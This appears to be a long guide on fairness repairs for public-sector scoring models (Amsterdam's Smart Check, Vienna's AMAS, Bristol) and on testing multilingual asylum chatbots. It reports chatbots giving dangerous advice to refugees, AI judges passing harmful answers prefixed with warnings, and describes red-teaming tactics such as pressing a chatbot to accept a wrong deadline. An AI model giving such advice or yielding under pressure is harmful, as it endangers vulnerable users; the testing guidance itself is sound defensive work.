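This is legally doubtful in much of the world. EU law has no general defence for direct discrimination, only narrow exceptions, according to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025). Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes one such exception in Dutch law, for measures that favour women or an ethnic or cultural minority, aim to reduce an actual disadvantage and are proportionate to that aim. It is unclear whether a higher threshold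 for a fraud check would qualify. UK law requires formally equal treatment but may also require an organisation to take account of group differences to avoid indirect discrimination, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024). In the United States, an algorithm that deliberately favours a disadvantaged group would probably be illegal, according to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025). A deployer should get legal advice before testing this repair. Reweighting and constraints are probably easier to defend, because they use group data only in training and the finished model gives identical applicants identical scores.

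The last option is to have staff decide the cases the model is uncertain about. Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to count as direct discrimination in the UK, because a model can be uncertain for many reasons besides a person's group. Indirect discrimination is the more likely legal risk. This option helps only if many cases are uncertain and staff decide them more fairly than the model would. Achterhold and colleagues tried a related method that changes decisions for people who score close to the threshold, but it had no effect because so few people did.

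### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first selection. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found a problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

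The model used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff could see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

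The training data were less reassuring. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

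Amsterdam decided to equalise the wrongly flagged share, so that no group would face a disproportionate number of needless investigations. The table gives the first model's results, with base rates calculated from the other figures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discoveries (share of flags that were wrong) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
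| Wrongly flagged share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |

Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes, so a city that looked only at precision would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The implied base rates resemble those of the training data and are so far above 7% that the table is little help in estimating how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

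The city then ran a silent trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in which experts checked the flagged cases without consequences for applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its own caseworkers for bias, which few deployers do, and found the opposite pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

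### The repair and the pilot

Amsterdam repaired the model by reweighting, using the same principle as in the Vienna example. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, the city gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applications. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

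The city did not try to correct other disparities, and the repair worsened at least one. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap grew. The difference in false discoveries between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

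The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project most strongly. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and exclude age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had both approved.

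The 2023 pilot started in April according to the city, and in June according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

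In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted another 12 months to refine the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account of the pilot. It reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than under the old method, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. These claims about performance contradict the journalists' findings. Both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, and this was enough to end the project under the city's own conditions.

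### Why did the bias reverse?

The threshold explains part of the failure, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases are problematic tends to score ordinary applicants too high, so a threshold of 0.56 flags too many of them. Lighthouse Reports considers this the likely reason for the extra investigations and says a higher threshold could easily have fixed the problem.

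A lower base rate doesn't explain it either. The share of applications wrongly flagged is the false positive rate times the share with nothing wrong. Suppose the repaired model wrongly flagged 13% of each group in data where 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications deserved investigation. Its false positive rates would be about 25% for Dutch applicants (13/53) and 33% for non-Dutch applicants (13/40). If only 10% of each group's applications deserved investigation during the pilot and those error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag about 22% of Dutch and 29% of non-Dutch applicants, so the bias should have returned in its original direction.

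The error rates may have changed because the applicants did. The training cases were people already selected for investigation, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. The silent trial used applications made partly during the pandemic, when different people may have needed welfare. The repair was sensitive to such changes because it balanced two opposite gaps. Among flagged applicants, a larger share of the Dutch were wrongly flagged, so the share of all applicants wrongly flagged could be equal for both groups only if the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. If that difference in flag rates narrowed among the new applicants, Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants.

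The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The ratio would be 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, meaning no difference. If both rates were twice as high, the interval would just exclude 1. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% figure without a confidence interval.

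The labels may also have shifted. A wrongful flag is one an investigator judged unnecessary, and investigators might judge differently when their decision affects a real person. The pilot wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, the same pattern the city had found among its caseworkers. If staff were more likely to see a problem in a migrant's application, flags on Dutch applicants would look wrong more often, whether the model or a caseworker made them. This is speculation, but the city could have tested it by asking two investigators to judge the same cases without seeing the applicant's name or nationality.

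The evidence can connect the threshold to the excess flags, but it can't show how much a changed population, chance or noisy labels contributed to the reversal, because the pilot had no comparison group. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model. But the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool, describes staff checking applications after the model had flagged them, and Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection. So nobody knows whom caseworkers alone would have chosen that summer. If they too had wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants and women, the applicants or the labels would be the more likely cause; otherwise, the model would be suspect.

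The journalists' reanalysis has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, although they saw no sign of manipulation and the results largely matched internal reports. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the repaired model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, so the journalists can't use them to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

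### More success in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues had better results with AMAS, a model that Austria's public employment service introduced in 2018 to decide which job seekers get support. People with a predicted chance of quick re-employment above 66% would get less help, so the harmful error was overestimating someone's chances. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, and the case was still before the courts when the study appeared.

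The researchers rebuilt the version for young adults from published coefficients and also trained a new model. They had records of 678 job seekers under 25, and used 70% to train the new model and the other 30% to test both. In the table, "wrongly denied support" means the share of people who found no work but who the model predicted would find it.

| Model | Misclassified | Wrongly denied support | Gap in wrongful denials (women minus men) |
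|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 33% | 7% | 19 points |
| AMAS with group thresholds | 36% | 11% | 4 points |
| New model | 31% | 13% | 23 points |
| New model, reweighted | 34% | 11% | 9 points |
| New model, inputs altered to hide gender | 36% | 19% | 6 points |
| New model, fairness constraint | 34% | 13% | 0 points |
| New model, group thresholds | 35% | 17% | 3 points |

Every repair narrowed the gap, and Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most did so without compromising performance. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points, but the models weren't very accurate to begin with. About 66% of the job seekers in the training data didn't find work, so a rule that predicted failure for everyone would misclassify about 34%, much the same as these models. Some repairs also involved a trade-off. For example, group thresholds on the new model cut the gap from 23 points to 3, but raised the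 share of people wrongly denied support from 13% to 17%.

The gaps are also imprecise, because the test data contained only about 200 people. The training and test cases came from the same 2014 survey, so the study didn't test whether the repairs still work after the population changes. It does show that a repair can work when the people tested resemble those in the training data.

It also shows how easily a repair could go in the wrong direction. Critics had faulted the main AMAS model for giving women lower chances of employment. Among young people in Vienna, the model gave women higher chances than men and so directed support away from them. A repair that raised women's scores because of the national model's results would have directed even more support away from these young women.

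### Failure in Bristol

Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, tested repairs on public data from Bristol, England. Their models predicted crime rates in the city's 34 electoral wards from data on jobs, school absence, free school meals and other factors. The researchers called a model unfair if its accuracy differed between wards with many members of an ethnic or religious group and wards with few.

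Researchers tried four repairs on four types of model and published results for four groups, which makes 64 attempts. When the models learned from the years up to 2021 and predicted 2022, the repairs reduced the gap by more than 25% in only three cases. When the researchers mixed all the years and split the records at random, the repairs did so in six. Some repairs widened the gap. In one case, adding copies of records with small random changes almost doubled it for wards with many Chinese residents.

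Bo and colleagues attribute the failed repairs to the data. The pandemic lowered recorded crime, a rule change affected free school meals in 2018, and census figures on ethnicity and religion arrive only once a decade. This could explain why repairs did worse on a later year, but they also failed in most of the random splits, where the passage of time matters less. Another likely reason is that there were too few examples. Most wards were less than 1% Chinese and one was 7.6%, so the "high" group must have contained only a few wards, and copying their records adds no information about other wards like them.

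The study gives good reason to test a repaired model on data from a later period, because a random split of old records can make a repair look more reliable than it is. It doesn't show that repairs usually fail for welfare or employment tools, since it concerns errors about areas and no agency used these models.

### When to repair and when to stop

Before paying for a repair, a deployer can ask whether it would launch the tool if every group had the tool's average error rate. If not, equalising error rates won't make the tool worth launching. AMAS fails this test because about a third of young job seekers would still be misclassified. Smart Check, as it performed in the pilot, also fails because it led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably.

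Repair is worth trying when the tool is clearly useful and the team knows what caused the disparity. If cases are missing, the team needs more data, and if past cases were selected in a skewed way, it may need to reweight them. It also needs outcome data it trusts, or it can't tell whether the repair worked. The team should choose the repair using one set of data and test it on a later, unused set, because if it tries enough repairs on the same data, one will eventually look fair by chance. The final test should include groups that the repair didn't target, such as parents in the Amsterdam case.

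If the recorded outcome mainly reflects the institution's own habits, the team should change the target before trying anything else. "Investigation worthy" was a doubtful target because it described what officials thought deserved their attention. Reweighting could make the model apply that judgement more evenly but couldn't correct it. If no better outcome data exists and nobody can collect it, the deployer should drop the model.

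It should also drop the project if the only effective repair is unlawful, or if the intrusion is out of proportion to the problem, as the Participation Council argued. Weerts points out that technical measures alone are never enough to prevent discrimination. Much depends on what happens to the people selected and whether they can get a wrong decision corrected in time.

Cancelling a model doesn't make the old process fair. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It also repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. A deployer that has measured its staff's errors should try to correct them too, for example with clearer rules on when to refer an application. De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

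## How is a chatbot tested before people in need rely on it?

Testers can run a scoring model on old cases and count its mistakes. A new chatbot has no old cases, so its testers have to write the questions, decide what a good answer is and read the chatbot's answers.

Suppose a small charity wants a chatbot to advise asylum seekers in English and Farsi. RSN's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* describes a similar project, a prototype for giving asylum seekers legal information, which grew out of RSN's work with Refugee Rights Turkey.

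### Four levels of evaluation

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) divides the evaluation of these tools into four levels. At Level 1, testers check whether the AI system performs as intended. At Level 2, they measure whether people start and keep using the product. At Level 3, they measure whether it changes what users think, feel and do, and at Level 4, whether it improves outcomes such as health or income.

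Most tests that a charity can run before launch belong to Level 1. Level 2 was originally broader. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, which introduced the playbook, defined it as whether the product makes meaningful interactions possible. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes it as whether users can access, understand and meaningfully interact with the tool. That wording suits people in need better than counting return visits, because a refugee with nowhere else to ask may keep using a bad chatbot, while someone who got the right answer the first time has no reason to come back. Letting clients try the chatbot before launch is a Level 2 test in this earlier sense.

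The playbook also sets a minimum for Level 1. The team chooses two or three criteria, at least one of them for safety, and agrees a pass mark for each. It collects at least 30 to 50 example questions that represent different users, and has experts review the answers. A charity with five employees could manage this. But 30 questions spread over two languages and several kinds of client can reveal only common faults.

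### Writing the questions

The charity first lists the chatbot's tasks, such as explaining an official letter, stating a deadline, finding free legal aid and recognising when a client needs help from a person. Then it lists the failures that could seriously hurt someone.

Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* is a good source for that second list. The organisation's linguists worked with Taraaz, a research nonprofit, to make 655 evaluations of how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered the kinds of questions refugees ask, comparing English with Farsi, Arabic, Pashto and Kurdish. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which could alert the government the person had fled. Another answer told someone enrolling an undocumented child in school to contact the local authorities, which risked detention and deportation.

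A third case involved a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who couldn't see a doctor because they lacked documents. In every non-English run, the models listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused and urged the person to get medical care.

General benchmarks would probably miss the first two failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that many developers use, so it is an easy way to compare models and rule out bad ones. But advice to contact an embassy is harmless for most people, so a general safety test is unlikely to penalise it. McElhinney and colleagues note that few public benchmarks are relevant to humanitarian work, and advise treating a vendor's own test data as only a starting point.

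Benchmark questions can also stop testing what they were meant to test when they are used in another country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes in ten languages. One question was meant to tempt the model into helping violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese answers were judged by Canadian standards, and the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the question no longer tested whether the model would help with a violation.

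Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), the public dataset from the work with the linguists, falls between a general benchmark and a test built from scratch. It contains 120 expert-written prompts about migration and asylum. The graders scored answers on whether they were practical, accurate, respectful, fair and safe, and on whether the model withheld information. The charity could learn a lot from these prompts, but the licence covers only non-commercial research and forbids using the data to build systems that remove human interpreters from asylum interviews. Developers may also have trained newer models on public questions, so the charity needs some unpublished ones.

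Frontline staff can supply test questions from case notes, with identifying details removed, and clients can say what they would type. The charity should write some questions in Farsi first and translate them into English. In the institutes' joint test, the translators used formal Farsi. Vij and colleagues point out that people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

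Someone qualified then has to decide what the correct answers are. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* includes a question from an Iranian in Milan asking how many days remain to appeal against a rejected asylum claim. Three language models gave figures of around 30 and 15 days, and their English and Farsi answers didn't always match. The charity needs an immigration lawyer, not just a fluent volunteer, to write down the facts a good answer must contain, the statements it must not contain, and the date the lawyer last checked the law.

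Finally, the charity agrees a severity scale before anyone sees an answer:

- **Correct and usable:** the client could safely act on it.
- **Minor fault:** awkward or incomplete, but unlikely to change what happens to the client.
- **Serious fault:** could cost the client money, an appointment or weeks of delay.
- **Dangerous:** could lead to detention, deportation, a lost right of appeal or an untreated illness.

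### Running and scoring the test

The charity should test the whole system that clients will use, including its instructions, document search, translation and safety filters. Testing the language model alone won't show, for example, that the search tool never finds the Farsi leaflet on appeals. Some tests should be whole conversations, because a client may not mention until the fourth message that they have no passport.

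Each test also needs several runs, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested emotional-support chatbots by having another model play users in distress. Even the steadiest chatbot's score on one measure of crisis handling ranged from 2 to 10 across repeated runs of the same test. Another chatbot never produced the same conversation twice, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

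The table shows invented results for the charity. The charity wrote 20 questions for clients with identity documents and 20 for clients without them. It asked the chatbot each question five times in each of the two languages, so each row covers 100 answers.

| Invented results | Correct and usable | Minor fault | Serious fault | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with documents | 91 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
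| English, without documents | 85 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Farsi, with documents | 82 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Farsi, without documents | 68 | 17 | 9 | 6 |

Overall, 82% of the answers are correct and fewer than 2% are dangerous. But six of the seven dangerous answers go to Farsi speakers without documents. If the charity requires that no group receive a dangerous answer in testing, the chatbot fails in Farsi.

The chatbot might still be useful to staff. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, reports that its early AI pilots met quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%. Staff had to review the answers before anyone could safely share them. The invented charity could have Farsi-speaking caseworkers check drafts, if they have time to read each one properly.

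Five runs may be too few to catch the worst failures. If a question produces a dangerous answer one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, five runs 33%, and ten runs 11%. The charity should repeat the questions on its danger list more often than the rest. But each row of the table still covers only 20 questions, so it is weak evidence about topics that the questions left out.

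### Paired tests

A paired test gives a tool two inputs that differ only in a group marker and compares the outputs. The charity could ask about a missed asylum interview once as Reza, a man, and once as Maryam, a woman. It should also send Reza's question twice, because the answers will vary even when the question is identical. A difference between Reza's and Maryam's answers matters only if it is larger than the difference between Reza's two answers.

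Suppose the charity tries 100 different pairs. In 88 of them both versions get the same severity rating, in 9 Maryam's answer is worse, and in 3 Reza's is. Only the 12 unequal pairs indicate which name gets worse answers. If the names made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would still occur about 15% of the time, so the charity would need to test more pairs before concluding that the names affect the answers.

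Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, ran a much larger paired test. They gave 11 language models transcripts of emergency calls and asked for a priority from 1, which needs no police response, to 5, which needs an immediate specialist response. There were 15 pairs of calls, five for each kind of marker:

- **Religion:** the caller mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name, or gave no such detail.
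- **Gender:** the person concerned was a woman or a man.
- **Race:** the caller described the suspect as a Black man, or didn't mention race.

The researchers ran each version 30 times per model in English and Mandarin Chinese, which produced 19,800 outputs. They varied the caller's opening and closing words but kept them the same for both versions in a pair. For each pair, they subtracted the average priority of one version from that of the other.

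Bias appeared almost entirely in scenarios where the right priority was unclear. In the six scenarios that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, the marker moved the priority by only 0.015 levels on average. In the other nine, such as a man loitering near a monument, it moved the priority by 0.207 levels on average, equivalent to moving about one call in five by a whole level. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine scenarios.

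Whether a detail raised or lowered a call's priority depended on the situation. Signs of Islam raised the priority of a call about an abandoned backpack in a subway station by 0.385 levels in English, but lowered the priority of the monument call by 0.233. A tester who averaged the two would report an increase of only 0.076 levels. A few models caused most of the drop in the monument scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by two levels in Mandarin. When a caller who had been followed home described the man as Black, the priority fell by 0.22 levels in English. The lower priority could harm the caller, and a tester who looks only for harsher treatment of suspects would miss it.

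Guey and colleagues conclude that bias "inverts in direction across languages", but their results mostly show the opposite. Nine of the 15 scenarios had bias in the same direction in both languages, three had it in opposite directions and three showed none. What changed more was its size:

| Average shift in priority, in levels | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
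| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All | 0.133 | 0.128 |

Gender bias was twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while racial bias was twice as large in English, so testing in only one language would have understated one or the other. The overall averages don't show these differences. The choice of model mattered even more than the language. DeepSeek V3.2's average shift was about eight times that of Llama 4 Maverick.

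The study has some weaknesses that a charity can avoid. In the race scenarios, one caller described the suspect's race and the other didn't, so the calls differed in how much information they gave. Adding a version in which the caller describes a white man would separate the effect of race from that of a fuller description. The 30 runs used only ten wordings, each repeated three times at temperature 0, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 separate calls would.

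The charity should concentrate its paired tests on questions where experienced caseworkers would hesitate, such as whether a client's situation is urgent enough for a same-day appointment. Questions with one clear legal answer will probably show little bias.

### What paired tests miss

A paired test finds no difference when both answers are equally bad, as when the chatbot tells both Reza and Maryam to contact the Iranian embassy. Guey and colleagues likewise measured differences without deciding which priority was correct, so their results can't show whether a model gave one caller too high a priority or the other too low.

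Giving everyone the same answer can also be wrong, because some people need different ones. A tourist who has lost a passport should contact their embassy, but a political refugee should not. A woman travelling alone may need to hear about women-only shelters. The lawyer and caseworkers should mark in advance which pairs should get the same answer. For the rest, they should score each answer against what that client needs.

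Markers can also be unrealistic. Few clients introduce themselves by religion and schooling, and Vohra and Ravikiran's experiments with hiring showed that models often recognise an obvious test of fairness. Real clients also differ in several ways at once. A man who left school at twelve may write short messages, misspell the name of a form and leave out an important date, and changing only the name in a test message reproduces none of this. The charity can instead use real messages, with permission and without identifying details, and have a caseworker rewrite each one in official language without changing the facts.

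Scenario testing can also find shared mistakes, and it doesn't need a pair. Testers ask an open question and look for assumptions in the answer. Farley and Forster suggest checking whether a career tool always steers people towards college, assumes that users are straight, or treats one kind of family as ideal. An asylum chatbot might assume that every client has a fixed address.

### Testing by the people affected

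Clients can often spot a false assumption faster than staff. McElhinney and colleagues ask aid agencies to have communities test the finished system in the languages they use, and to look for subtle mistranslations, dropped negations and missed cultural context. They also ask testers to look for wrong assumptions about people's documents or registration, and for people the tool excludes in ways visible only inside a household.

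When a translation drops a negation, the error is easy to overlook because the sentence still reads well. If "You do not need a passport to register" loses its "not", an eligible family might not try to register. The charity could collect every sentence in which a word such as "not", "unless" or "before" changes what the client should do, then show the Farsi version to a native speaker who hasn't read the English and ask what they would do next. This is a better check than asking whether the translation looks right.

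To check assumptions about documents, testers can play clients who have no passport, whose papers are in a former husband's name, or whose registration card has expired. They note whether each client could safely take the next step the chatbot recommends. Someone whose birth certificate burned in a house fire, for example, can't upload it. Questions about the household need separate testers for the husband and the wife, since a couple who share one phone may not be able to ask the same things.

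Testers should also try to make the chatbot fail, which is called adversarial testing or red-teaming. They might mix Farsi and English, send half a sentence, insist on a wrong deadline until the chatbot agrees, or pretend to be an official asking about a client. They should do this in every language, because in the joint government test, protections against attempts to trick the models were the weakest of the five types tested and were generally weaker outside English. Asking in Farsi can also expose more basic failures, such as answering in English, which one of the two models did 35% of the time.

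People who have been through the asylum system know tricks and misunderstandings that a software team wouldn't think of, but the testing can distress or expose them. They should use invented cases instead of their own, be free to stop, and have someone to talk to afterwards. The charity needs to store the conversations securely, because even an invented case can reveal a real route or contact.

Some nonprofits already run such tests on a useful scale. Farley and Forster report that CareerVillage worked with more than 20 youth organisations while testing its career guide, Coach, and received over 700 pieces of feedback. Quill, a literacy nonprofit, runs three rounds of bias testing before it launches an activity, partly with a council of teachers. Teachers can judge feedback on an essay, but they may not notice how it feels to a struggling student, so Quill's testing would be stronger if it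 included students.

McElhinney and colleagues want agencies to treat what communities find as evidence when deciding whether to launch a chatbot. If Farsi speakers find a danger that nobody can fix, the charity shouldn't treat it as a suggestion for the next version.

### Safety filters in English and Farsi

Many chatbots have a safety filter, or guardrail, that checks each answer against a written policy and can block it. The filter is often a language model too, so it can have the same weaknesses in other languages as the chatbot it checks.

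*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested this with 60 scenarios about asylum, 30 in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small each answered all 60, giving 180 answers. Three filters then checked each answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. One of the researchers, who speaks Farsi and knows refugee work, also scored the answers.

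Two filters, FlowJudge and Glider, scored answers on five-point scales, and for these a changed verdict means a difference of at least two points. The third, based on GPT-5-nano, only passed or failed an answer. The table combines the results for the three chatbots.

| Filter | English answers, against the human | Farsi answers, against the human | Verdicts that changed with the policy's language |
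|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0.4 points too generous | 0.8 points too generous | 3 of 180 |
| Glider | 1.3 points too strict | 1.3 points too strict | 78 of 180 |
| GPT-5-nano | Failed 18 of 90 (human: 2) | Failed 11 of 90 (human: 5) | 27 of 180 |

The GPT-5-nano failures in the table are for the English policy. With the Farsi policy, GPT-5-nano failed 7 English answers and 13 Farsi ones. A charity could therefore change which language looks worse just by translating its policy.

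FlowJudge was the most consistent filter, but probably because its scores were lenient for nearly everything. With the English policy, it gave Mistral Small 4.65 for its Farsi answers and 4.20 for its English ones, while the human gave 3.55 and 4.10. A charity that relied on FlowJudge would have concluded that Mistral Small served Farsi speakers better than English speakers, the opposite of what the human found.

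The filters' explanations were also unreliable. Glider criticised an answer for names that weren't in it, and another explanation treated the user as Syrian though the question didn't mention nationality. In one run, FlowJudge described the information in the Milan answers on appeal deadlines as factual, though it had no way to look it up.

The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only one human grader and 30 distinct scenarios, and only the GPT-5-nano filter was run more than once. Even so, the reversals are a strong reason to test a filter in each language before relying on it to block dangerous answers. The charity should run known dangerous answers, such as the embassy advice, through the filter and count how many it blocks. It should do the same with good answers, because a filter as strict as Glider could leave Farsi speakers with no answer.

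### Can another model do the grading?

Reading 400 answers at three minutes each takes 20 hours, so many teams have a second language model score them, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. It often works well in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research on this method, cites a 2023 study in which strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

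The evidence for other languages is much weaker. The same survey found that 8 of 33 multilingual studies never checked their judge against people or known answers. Others checked it only in English, where it was least likely to fail. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models in 25 languages and found that their verdicts were often inconsistent across languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and larger models did not reliably do better.

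In the joint government test, the judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 8.9% in Farsi and less than 5% in Kiswahili. Developers have far more text to train on in Japanese than in Kiswahili, so a charity can't predict how well a judge will work in a language from the amount of training text available.

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. The judge often passed these answers because of the warning. It also missed Farsi refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer, although polite refusals in Farsi often begin with an explanation. The judge also didn't catch the difference between two answers about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. The English answer advised reporting him and avoiding contact, while the Farsi answer advised talking to him.

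The asylum evaluations show a similar pattern. Respond Crisis Translation's linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy between languages in 241 cases, while the AI judge flagged them in 159. The linguists often marked fairness as "unsure", but the judge never did. The judge also sometimes credited answers with safety warnings they didn't contain. It was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models being tested, and models tend to favour their own text. Neither the judge nor the linguists were a perfect standard for factual accuracy. Taraaz notes that the judge couldn't search the web and that the linguists didn't always check every law and organisation.

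Using several AI judges may help less than it seems, because judges that share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. Fu and Liu found that combining models made verdicts more consistent across languages. But *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, found that AI judges agreed with each other more than with people and gave nearly everything a top score.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that LLM judges score some languages systematically higher than others, so a single pass mark can accept very different shares of answers in different languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and its instructions separately for each language.

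The charity can do this with the answers its staff have already scored. It should compare verdicts by severity, because overall agreement can be misleading. In the invented table, 7 of the 200 Farsi answers are dangerous. A judge that labelled every answer safe would miss all seven but still match the staff's verdicts on the other 193, or 96.5%.

An AI judge is probably most reliable when it is given the lawyer's answer and a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot gave the correct deadline. Even then, it may rely on what it learned in training instead of the lawyer's answer. The charity could use it to sort routine answers, but people who speak the language should read every answer to a question on the danger list and a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

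### Testing again after a change

As with the camp chatbot, a chatbot needs to be tested again when its model, instructions, documents or safety filter change, because even a small change can have wide effects. For example, a new instruction to "keep answers short" might cause the chatbot to leave out the warning that refugees should not contact their embassy.

Staff should compare the new results with the old ones question by question, because an update that corrects ten minor faults and adds one dangerous answer raises the share of correct answers but makes the chatbot less safe. The charity should also keep some test questions from the people who write the chatbot's instructions. Otherwise they will adjust the chatbot until it passes those questions, and it may still fail on the different ones that clients ask. When a question is no longer useful or the law behind it has changed, staff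 can replace it with one that a client recently asked.

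## How is a tool tried out with real staff and clients?

A tool that passes every laboratory test can still work badly for the people who use it. Clients may leave out a crucial fact, misread a correct answer, or be unable to open the page on an old phone. Staff may accept a wrong score because they are busy, ignore a correct one, or overrule the tool more often for some clients than for others. A deployer can find these problems only by trying the tool with real people, so it should start with the steps that can do the least harm.

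### Good chatbots, poor results

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with 1,298 British adults. The researchers gave participants written medical situations, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked them to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

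When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but named a relevant condition less often.

In the transcripts, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less than when working alone. One reason was that users left out information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Users also often left a relevant condition out of their answers after a chatbot had named it, a further loss of at least 34 points. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of them correct, and users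 were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

Testing with exam questions or simulated users did not predict these failures. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it chose the right action 57% of the time, and the situations that were hard for it mostly differed from those that were hard for people. A charity therefore can't test a tool on simulated clients instead of real ones.

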